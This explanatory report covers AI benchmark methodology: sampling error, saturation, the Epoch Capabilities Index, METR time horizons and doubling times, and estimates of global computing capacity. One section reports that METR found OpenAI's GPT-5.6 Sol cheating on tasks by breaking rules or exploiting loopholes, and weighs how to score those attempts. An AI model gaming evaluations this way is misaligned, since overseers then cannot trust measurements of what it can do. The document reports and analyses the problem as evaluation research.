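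Testers must also decide how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a model may use on each task. Epoch AI limits FrontierMath attempts to a million tokens and makes the model answer once it has used 660,000. The limit was 100,000 until November 2025, when Epoch AI raised it because models kept running out. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that it then retested only a selection of recent, high-scoring models, so a trend from the older scores to the newer ones includes the effect of the higher limit. Technical failures can also affect scores. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, connection errors affected 8 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, and it generally counted those as wrong. Grok 4 scored 2%, or one problem out of 48.

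### Repeating attempts and working out the error

Models give different answers on different attempts, so testers often run each task several times. They can report the average success rate or the share of tasks solved at least once, known as pass@k for k attempts. Pass@k can be much higher than the average. A model with a 30% chance of solving each problem on every attempt would have a pass@10 of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. Real problems differ in difficulty, so extra attempts help less than this. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, GPT-5 solved only 46% of the problems at least once in 32 runs. Still, the ordinary GPT-5.4 reached 38% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 with ten attempts, matching the headline score of the stronger Pro version. Pass@k is useful when someone can recognise the right answer among many wrong ones, as with a mathematical proof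 that software can check.

The number of tasks limits precision as well. If we treat the tasks as a random sample of similar ones, the standard error of a score p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% interval is about 1.96 standard errors either side. For a score of 60%:

- on 43 problems, the standard error is 7.5 points and the interval runs from 45% to 75%;
- on 500 problems, the standard error is 2.2 points and the interval runs from 56% to 64%.

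Halving the confidence interval around a benchmark score takes four times as many tasks, so a narrow lead on a small benchmark may be due to chance. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* called GPT-5 Pro's record of 13% statistically insignificant because the model had solved only one more problem than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

The formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. Epoch AI uses 41 of the revised Tier 4's 43 problems for scoring, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of 41. For that score, the formula would give an upper limit of 102%. The Wilson interval, which Dan and colleagues use for their scores, runs from 87% to 99.6%.

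When two models attempt the same problems, we can compare them more precisely by looking only at the problems where their results differ. The software company Vellum reproduces OpenAI's table, in which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scores 87.8%, or 36 of the 41 problems. The two models' results must therefore differ on at least four problems. If the models were equally good, there would be a one-in-eight chance that four differences all favoured the same model, so even this ten-point lead could be luck.

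Scores on small tests can also change noticeably between identical runs. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a model that solved 11 of 15 customer-service tasks, then 13 of the same 15 in an identical rerun. Changing the harness lowered another model's score from 10 to 6. Rerunning a test averages out the variation between identical runs, but it can't make up for having only 15 tasks.

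A sampling interval does not account for faulty tasks. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) found that the scores of neighbouring systems in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the error from the benchmark's faulty tests.

### Scoring and comparing with people

Most benchmarks for AI agents score each task as pass or fail, which is easy to automate but loses information. Hu rescored results from ALE-Bench, a programming contest with numerical scores, only by whether each system beat the median human. The top ten systems tied, although their contest scores separated them clearly. In another test, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the pass mark did not measure.

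ARC-AGI-3 gives more detailed scores because it compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This baseline is more demanding than a typical person's performance because it excludes people who gave up or failed. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on the same scale.

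ARC Prize says people can solve every game, which is compatible with testers averaging 48% if different people solve different games or take extra steps. A model that scored 50% could therefore beat the average tester and still be well short of a perfect score. The testers also worked under different conditions from the model, attempting about nine games in a 90-minute session, or roughly ten minutes per game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

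### Saturation and revised benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel, Soni and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly half of 60 language-model benchmarks were saturated, and that saturation was more common in older ones. Benchmarks that experts put together lasted longer. Keeping the test data private made no clear difference, which suggests that leaked answers are not the main reason benchmarks saturate.

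When FrontierMath Tier 4 was new, in July 2025, the best model solved 3 of its 48 problems (6.3%), according to *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025). Fourteen months later, in September 2026, Astra scored 97.6% on a revised set, with seven problems removed and twelve corrected. Even if Astra would have failed all nineteen of those problems in their original form, it would have solved 28 of the original 48 (58%), so the revision explains less than half of the rise. The bigger token budget may also have contributed.

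The usual response to saturation is a harder test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 mathematical problems that were still unsolved in August 2026 and gave each system $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them, or 3%. Because the problems were unsolved, no solution could have been in the training data when the test was put together. Hu argues that harder tests only postpone saturation and that partial credit would keep existing tasks useful for longer. Partial credit works for a program's speed, where there is always something left to measure, but it is harder to apply to a mathematical answer that is either right or wrong.

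A test that no longer separates the best systems can still rank the others. On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Anthropic's Opus 5 scores 99.4% and its Fable 5.1 scores 99.1%, with overlapping intervals, but the weakest of the eleven systems is clearly behind at 87.2%.

### Benchmark scores and useful work

The best recent evidence that benchmark scores reflect useful ability comes from mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints on a major research archive acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Mathematicians would have had little reason to use or credit a system that was only good at tests. Some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose AI use, but that seems unlikely to explain a sixfold rise in four months.

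A model's high scores in one field are weaker evidence of its ability in another. Epoch AI found that Astra led on mathematics benchmarks in September but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering.

Results are much worse on long office tasks. GDPx, a benchmark SemiAnalysis released on 2 November 2026, gives models up to eight hours for assignments in eleven fields. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the best model completed 12% of the work and that nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. One finance task involves searching about 2,000 files for a mock company takeover. SemiAnalysis contrasts GDPx with GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of professional tasks, which puts all the necessary details in the prompt. In most jobs, people have to find those details themselves.

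GDPx probably resembles real jobs more than FrontierMath does, but a zero on it doesn't mean a model is useless to an accountant, because a model can fail an eight-hour assignment after doing most of it correctly, and a person could finish the rest. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in biology and cybersecurity. Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 were just as low sixteen months earlier, so the 12% may soon be out of date.

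Users sometimes dislike a model that tests well. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did well on published benchmarks in November 2026, but thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes the feedback as mostly negative. His main complaint is that the model solves extremely hard problems but often fails to understand what the user wants. This is one blogger's reading of other people's reactions, so it is weaker evidence than a controlled test. But most benchmarks would not detect this fault, because they state the task precisely.

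## Combining test results into a trend

Most benchmarks can distinguish between the best systems for only a year or two, so a longer record of AI progress has to combine several tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon both do this but measure difficulty differently.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. They assume that a model has a single level of ability, that a benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and that these three numbers determine the score:

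score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, scores jump from near zero to near 100% as models improve, while a mix of easy and hard tasks gives a gentler curve.

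The index can compare two models that were not tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks. The table shows four models from a dataset that Epoch AI published with the index. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME is a practice set for an American high-school mathematics competition.

| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
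|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 70% | – | – | 116.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 91% | 7% | – | 126.1 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | – | 82% | 17% | 143.5 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | – | 91% | 27% | 149.6 |

Llama 2 and GPT-5 have no test in common here. But GPT-4o mini did very well on GSM8K and very badly on OTIS Mock AIME, so the second test must be much harder. o4-mini's results link OTIS Mock AIME to FrontierMath in the same way.

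The OTIS column is enough to try out the formula. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is −2.59 for GPT-4o mini and 2.31 for GPT-5. The difference is 4.90 over 23.6 index points, so the slope is about 0.21 per point, and the difficulty (where the expected score is 50%) is about 138.5. With these values, the formula predicts a score of 74% for o4-mini, which got 82%. Errors like this are inevitable because no single number captures everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues choose the abilities, difficulties and slopes that keep the squared errors small across all the scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

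The test scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore give one old benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Only differences between values are meaningful, and small differences are not very meaningful. In Epoch AI's dataset, GPT-5 gets 150.0 at medium effort and 149.6 at high effort, even though it did better at high effort on both of the tests listed for that setting.

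Epoch AI refits the whole model when new results arrive, so a model's value can change slightly even if no one retests it. The index also has the faults of its benchmarks, and some of the scores come from developers, who may publish only their best ones. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running its own tests and requiring at least four benchmarks per model. Specialised models are a harder problem. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a benchmark that uses images. The more programming benchmarks the index includes, the better a company that concentrates on programming will look.

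The Intelligence Index from the ranking firm Artificial Analysis is simpler. It is a weighted average of scores on a set of tests, and the firm issues a new version when it changes the set. Suppose a model scores 95, 90 and 40 on three equally weighted tests, for an average of 75. If the firm replaces the easiest test with one on which the model scores 20, the average falls to 50. Scores from different versions are therefore not comparable, and a chart that joined these two would show a decline even though the model hadn't changed. The ECI avoids this problem by estimating how hard the new test is, but readers can't check its statistical model by hand.

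On the paper's scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units of ability a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or 13 points on the public index. Ho and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of more training compute from that of better algorithms. They looked at three families of Llama models, because models within a family share a training method and differ mainly in scale. From these they estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, ability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year with constant compute, more than half the actual trend. But their range runs from no reduction to a fiftyfold reduction a year, so the estimate only weakly supports forecasts of what would happen if hardware growth slowed.

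### METR's time horizon

METR first times people on tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to work as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less sensitive to one very slow time than the ordinary mean. If nobody has completed the task, METR estimates its length. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks that take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.

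Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is almost the same formula as for the ECI, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. The important difference is that Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the AI models' own scores, whereas METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance from the time humans take to complete it. METR also gives similar tasks less weight, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

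Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, makes a good example. On the older suite of 170 tasks, METR put its horizon at 289 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The slope follows from these two figures:

- The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.42 doublings.
- At 80% success the odds are four to one, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.386. At 50% it is zero.
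- The log-odds therefore fall by 1.386/3.42, or about 0.41, each time the task length doubles.

An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so the log-odds are −0.30 and the predicted success rate is 43%. The table gives the results for other lengths.

| Length of task for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
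| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, with no sharp drop at the 50% horizon. It fails more than a quarter of one-hour tasks and completes a third of those that take two working days. Near the middle of the curve, doubling the task length lowers the success rate by only about ten percentage points, so a ten-point error in the measured rate can double or halve the estimated horizon. The old suite had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, and with 14 tasks the standard error of a 50% success rate is 13 points. This helps explain why METR's 95% interval for the 289-minute horizon ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes.

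The horizon measures task length by how long a person would take, but people often misread it as the time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. When METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, around its horizon at the time, the model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

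### Doubling times

METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the models that set a record when they came out, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the horizon's doubling time. The doubling times in the table come from METR (2026), which compared the old and new suites in January. The last column shows the new suite's figures as growth per year.

| Models included | Old suite | New suite | Growth per year, new suite |
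|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The forecast depends heavily on the trend's starting year. Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes on the new suite. The horizon would have to double almost five times to reach a working month of 167 hours. That would take about 32 months if it doubles every 196 days, but only 15 months if it doubles every 89 days. If something changed in 2024, the trend fitted to the shorter period is the better guide to the near future, but it uses data from fewer models. Only 11 record-setting models have results on the new suite, including those from 2023. METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the 89-day estimate.

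Changing the tasks also changed the trend. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, so the trend line became steeper. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 is about 20% shorter, which makes growth about 26% faster, although METR describes progress as 20% faster. The doubling time since 2019 didn't change, partly because METR reused its old results for the earliest models.

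*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies a more basic problem with doubling times. It re-analyses METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises at all between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

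This could explain some of the fast growth since 2024, because the best models were crossing that easy stretch. METR's horizons on the new suite are about 5 minutes for GPT-4o (May 2024) and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), which implies a doubling time of about 80 days. The doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, nine months later, was about 113 days. Both estimates are rough because each uses only two models. But 113 days is still much shorter than 196, and the second period lies outside the easy stretch, so the shape of the scale probably doesn't explain the whole acceleration.

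### The March correction and the shortage of long tasks

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had included a penalty on steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, which passes most of the tasks, a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January figures for those models are somewhat too high. The effect on the trend is small, because a 20% reduction equals about a month of progress at the 89-day doubling time.

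Other defensible choices make a bigger difference to the estimated horizons of the strongest models. METR tried several on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 hours |
| Allowance for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
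| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same allowance | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The second row is odd because giving the model better results lowers its horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the standard curve can only fit those failures by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% point to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

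Leaving out the public tasks removes, among others, five machine-learning research problems on which Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well. Those scores would be suspect if the model had trained on the problems, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The adjustment for errors in task length is the least certain of these adjustments. METR found that 80% of individual human times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of its estimates within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have had their lengths overestimated, which inflates the horizons of models near the top of the range. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would lower the leading models' horizons by around 30%, but it can't rule out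 anything from zero to 60%.

Most of these problems would shrink if METR had more long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and none longer than 30 hours. METR had human times for only five of those 31. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model that strong passes so many of the tasks that few are left for estimating the task length at which its success rate falls to half.

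### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run in its standard harness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Scoring the attempts this way gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting the same attempts as successes gave over 270 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World.

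The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is more than a year of progress at the 89-day rate. The difference depends entirely on how METR treats the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures probably underestimates the model, since it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them removes results from several of the longest tasks, which contribute most of the information about a strong model. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The safest reading is that Sol achieved 11.3 hours within the rules and that its upper limit is unknown.

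### Objections to time horizons

The most common objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work. They are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that software can check. METR largely agrees. It describes a two-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours, not someone who already knows the project. It has also found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when reviewers judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. So an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand an AI agent a day of an experienced employee's work.

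METR defends its estimate of how fast time horizons grow more firmly than its estimates of how long they are. In January, one of its researchers wrote that he stands by the long-run growth rate but has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours (METR, 2026). METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the lengths of the horizons differed widely. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every seven months, operating a computer by sight lags three to four years behind.

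In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the trend itself. In November 2026 he compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, OpenAI's internal task horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. This evidence is valuable because the tasks are real. But four months is little more than one expected doubling, and staff may give a better model harder work, which would hide some of its improvement. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has published less detail than OpenAI.

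Others object to the 50% bar, since few employers would accept work that fails half the time. METR replies that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves. The curve in the worked example gives Opus 4.5 a 98% horizon of about 22 seconds, but very little data supports the curve that far out. METR also notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. A model that improves only on very long tasks can even end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

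The shortage of human timings worries METR more. Random errors in task lengths barely affect the long-run trend, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But most of the longest tasks have only estimated times. If METR consistently overestimates or underestimates those, it could misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025, when the leading models reached that range. METR also leaves out people who gave up or failed, often for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Including them would make the measured task lengths longer.

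Horizons differ so much between fields that it is useful to track an important field separately. The UK's AI Security Institute has a separate series for cybersecurity, which METR's suite mixes with software engineering and machine learning. Epoch AI also publishes a Cyber ECI, which uses many security benchmarks that the general index leaves out. A faster trend in either series would not contradict METR's, because security skills can improve at a different rate from other skills.

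### Evidence of acceleration

If the horizon doubles at regular intervals, the ECI should rise in a straight line, so both measures would show acceleration as an upward bend. When Epoch AI launched the index, it estimated that a gain of five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. At 13 points a year, the horizon would double about every four and a half months, which fits METR's results since 2023.

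Both measures show faster progress from 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' ability grew by 0.35 units a year until around April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year after that, or 1.95 times as fast. They compare this with METR's original paper, which suggested that the doubling time might have fallen from seven months to four that year, making growth 1.75 times as fast.

The ECI result is not convincing by itself. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38% of the time on average. They set the threshold for detection at a factor of two, and the real data fell just short of it. METR's result makes a real change more likely, but the two measures cover many of the same models and both favour tasks that are easy to grade. The cause is also uncertain. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,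 are the obvious candidate, but the first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, after the fitted date of the acceleration, though that date could easily be a few months off.

It is harder to tell whether progress sped up again after October 2025. On 5 November 2026 METR published a study of Anthropic, based on eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR widened the range to 1.3–3 to allow for other uncertainties. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it calls that number very uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

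The 1.9 comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes by Hugo Bowne, that version uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's because too few results link those benchmarks to the public ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi concedes that the public models alone could support a different account, with one jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

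The public can't verify this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. It also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A second acceleration at Anthropic is plausible, but so far the evidence for it comes from one company's data, and the public indices can't confirm it.

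METR's older suite couldn't settle the matter because the strongest models had become too capable for it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's report on it. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The models did worse where the work required judgement. They did not score philosophical arguments as well as people did, and when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

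## Estimating world computing capacity from spending and prices

The other half of monitoring is the hardware on which AI systems run. Nobody has a list of the world's computers, but market researchers record roughly how much people spend on them. The oldest practical way to estimate the stock starts from that spending. For each year, the estimator multiplies spending by the computing speed a dollar bought, then by the share of that year's purchases still in use, and adds up the years:

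stock in year T = sum over years y of (spending in y × FLOP/s per dollar in y × share of y's purchases still in use in T)

Researchers can use the formula without knowing how many machines exist or where they are, but the spending and the price must refer to the same goods. Most problems with published estimates come from a mismatch between the two.

### The 2007 inventory

Estimates based on spending have relied on an earlier estimate that counted devices. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011), by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López, inventories the world's information technology from 1986 to 2007. For each kind of device, they multiplied the number installed by the performance of one device, as they explain in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute* (2012). They used about 300 sources for computation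 alone. The count covers general-purpose computers, from supercomputers to pocket calculators, and three kinds of specialised chip: graphics processors, the microcontrollers in cars and microwave ovens, and the signal processors in modems and CD players.

The world's total computing capacity rose from 7.3 × 10¹⁴ instructions a second in 1986 to about 2 × 10²⁰ in 2007, an average increase of 81% a year. General-purpose computers made up only 3% of the 2007 total. Graphics processors had been the largest group since the mid-1990s.

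Hilbert and López counted instructions because most records from the 1980s and 1990s gave speeds in instructions per second. They admit that this measure favours some computer designs over others. Speeds for graphics processors were usually given in FLOP/s, so Hilbert and López had to convert them, and their total depends heavily on that conversion. Later estimates treat an instruction as roughly equal to a FLOP, which is accurate enough for an order-of-magnitude estimate but not for much more.

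Hilbert and López also describe the spending method, which other researchers had used for business servers, and say that the choice between the two methods usually depends on what records exist. Their website lists later updates for storage and telecommunications but none for computation, so anyone who wanted a newer computing figure had to extrapolate from 2007 or work from spending.

### Naik's estimate and the check against world product

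Naik (2014) compiled notes on the subject for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He guessed that the world's computers could do 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP/s if they all ran at full capacity. He doesn't show how he got this range, but he cites a doubling time of 14 months for specialised chips. At that rate, the 2007 total would have reached 1.3 × 10²² by 2014, near the bottom of his range. MIRI's *The world's distribution of computation (initial findings)* presents the notes as a "quick and dirty" starting point for other researchers.

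AI Impacts' *Global computing capacity*, first published in February 2016, tests Naik's estimate by working out what the hardware would cost. The cheapest hardware AI Impacts knew of cost about $3 per GFLOP/s (a billion operations a second). If hardware lasts three years, owners must replace a third of it each year, which costs $1 a year for each GFLOP/s of capacity. The low end of Naik's range, 10²² FLOP/s, is 10¹³ GFLOP/s, so maintaining it would cost $10 trillion a year. World product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, was about $80 trillion. The low end would have taken about 13% of that, and the high end about 1,300%.

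Even the low end is 7 to 33 times what the world seems to have spent on hardware in 2015, although the calculation uses the cheapest rate for everything. Grace (2016) did a similar check that doesn't depend on how long hardware lasts. She tripled Naik's figure to allow for two more years of growth and found that the whole stock would be worth between 40% and 4,000% of the world's wealth.

The 2007 inventory passes the same test. At about $5 per billion instructions a second, its hardware would have been worth around $1 trillion, or 1.5% of world product. This suggests that Naik went wrong by assuming that growth had continued at the old rate.

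### AI Impacts' estimate for 2015

AI Impacts then made its own estimate from spending. The table gives each step, with capacities in FLOP/s.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware spending in 2015 | $300 billion | $1,500 billion |
| Capacity bought at $3 per GFLOP/s | 1 × 10²⁰ | 5 × 10²⁰ |
| Three years of purchases | 3 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Adjusted for likely errors | 7.5 × 10¹⁹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
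| Low end raised to the 2007 total | 2 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |

The spending range is wide because the market reports disagree. The data firm Statista put expected spending at $418 billion for 2012 but $987 billion for 2013, and AI Impacts couldn't find out why. The reports probably differ in what they count as hardware.

The fourth row allows for several errors. Buyers don't always choose the cheapest hardware, and they probably bought less in 2013 and 2014 than in 2015, so the stock should be smaller than calculated. But some hardware lasts longer than three years, and prices had fallen a little by early 2016, which would make the stock larger. AI Impacts guessed that the net effect was a reduction of less than a factor of four, and applied it only to the low end. This put the low end below the 2007 inventory. The world is unlikely to have had less computing capacity in 2015 than in 2007,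 so AI Impacts raised the low end again. The final range takes its lower limit from Hilbert and López and its upper limit from the uncorrected spending calculation.

The result is 0.3% to 1.9% of world product, which is believable, but it would mean that the stock had grown by at most 25% a year since 2007, after growing by about 80% a year for two decades. AI Impacts suggests that prices had stopped falling as fast or that people had cut their spending, but doesn't claim to know.

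The prices may partly explain the slow growth. The 2007 check uses $5 per billion instructions a second, and the 2015 estimate uses $3 per billion FLOP/s, which implies that computing became only 40% cheaper in eight years. Such a small fall in price makes slow growth almost inevitable. The two prices come from different sources and use different units, so an error in one of them could easily explain the slowdown. AI Impacts has since marked the page as out of date and says it may have been inaccurate even for 2015.

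### Why faster growth means a smaller stock

Tripling one year's purchases assumes that people bought the same capacity in each of the three years. If purchases were growing, people bought less in the earlier years, so the total is lower. If the capacity bought grows by a factor of g each year, the three-year total is 1 + 1/g + 1/g² times the latest year's purchases. The table applies this formula to the high estimate of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s bought in 2015.

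| Growth in capacity bought per year | Stock, if hardware lasts three years | Stock, if hardware lasts forever |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 × 10²¹ | no limit |
| 25% | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| 86% | 9.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| 150% | 7.8 × 10²⁰ | 8.3 × 10²⁰ |

At 86% annual growth, the rate Hilbert and López found for specialised chips, the stock is about 40% smaller than with no growth. This is because the latest year's purchases are fixed here, so faster growth means that less was bought in earlier years. Faster growth gives a larger stock in the more usual method, which projects forwards from an old figure, as Naik did.

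The bottom row is close to the recent market for AI chips, where Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the total stock of capacity would be only 7% larger if chips never wore out than if they lasted three years, so having little evidence on lifespans hardly affects the estimates.

### AI Impacts' estimate for early 2023

AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) covers only graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs, but applies the formula to each year instead of tripling one year's figure. The table lists its assumptions and gives the results in units of 10²¹ FLOP/s.

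| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU market | Exponential growth before 2017, none from 2022 to 2023 | Slow growth before 2017, fast growth after | Flat from 2010 to 2017, exponential growth into 2023 |
| FLOP/s per dollar | Trend for machine-learning GPUs | Trend for all GPUs | Trend for the best-value GPUs |
| Lifespan | 3 years on average | 6 years on average | Every GPU since 2010 still works |
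| GPU capacity | 1.40 | 3.95 | 7.71 |
| TPU capacity | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Total | 1.41 | 3.98 | 7.77 |

The market figures, for 2017 to 2022, come from consulting firms whose full reports are paywalled, so AI Impacts couldn't check exactly what the figures include.

The lifespans are even less certain. The six-year average comes from anecdotal claims, and the three-year average from a study of the GPUs in Titan, an American supercomputer. AI Impacts assumes that lifespans follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If the average is six years, 98% of GPUs still work after three years and 50% after six. If the average is three years, 50% still work after three years and 2% after six.

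AI Impacts measures GPUs at 32-bit precision. It relies on Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), who found no significant difference between the price trends at 16 and 32 bits. But prices can follow the same trend at very different levels. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the price of an H100 at about $30,700 in 2023, which is 46 cents per GFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic but 1.6 cents at 8 bits. The TPU figures are at 16 bits, so the total also mixes precisions, but this has little effect because TPUs contribute less than 1% of the total.

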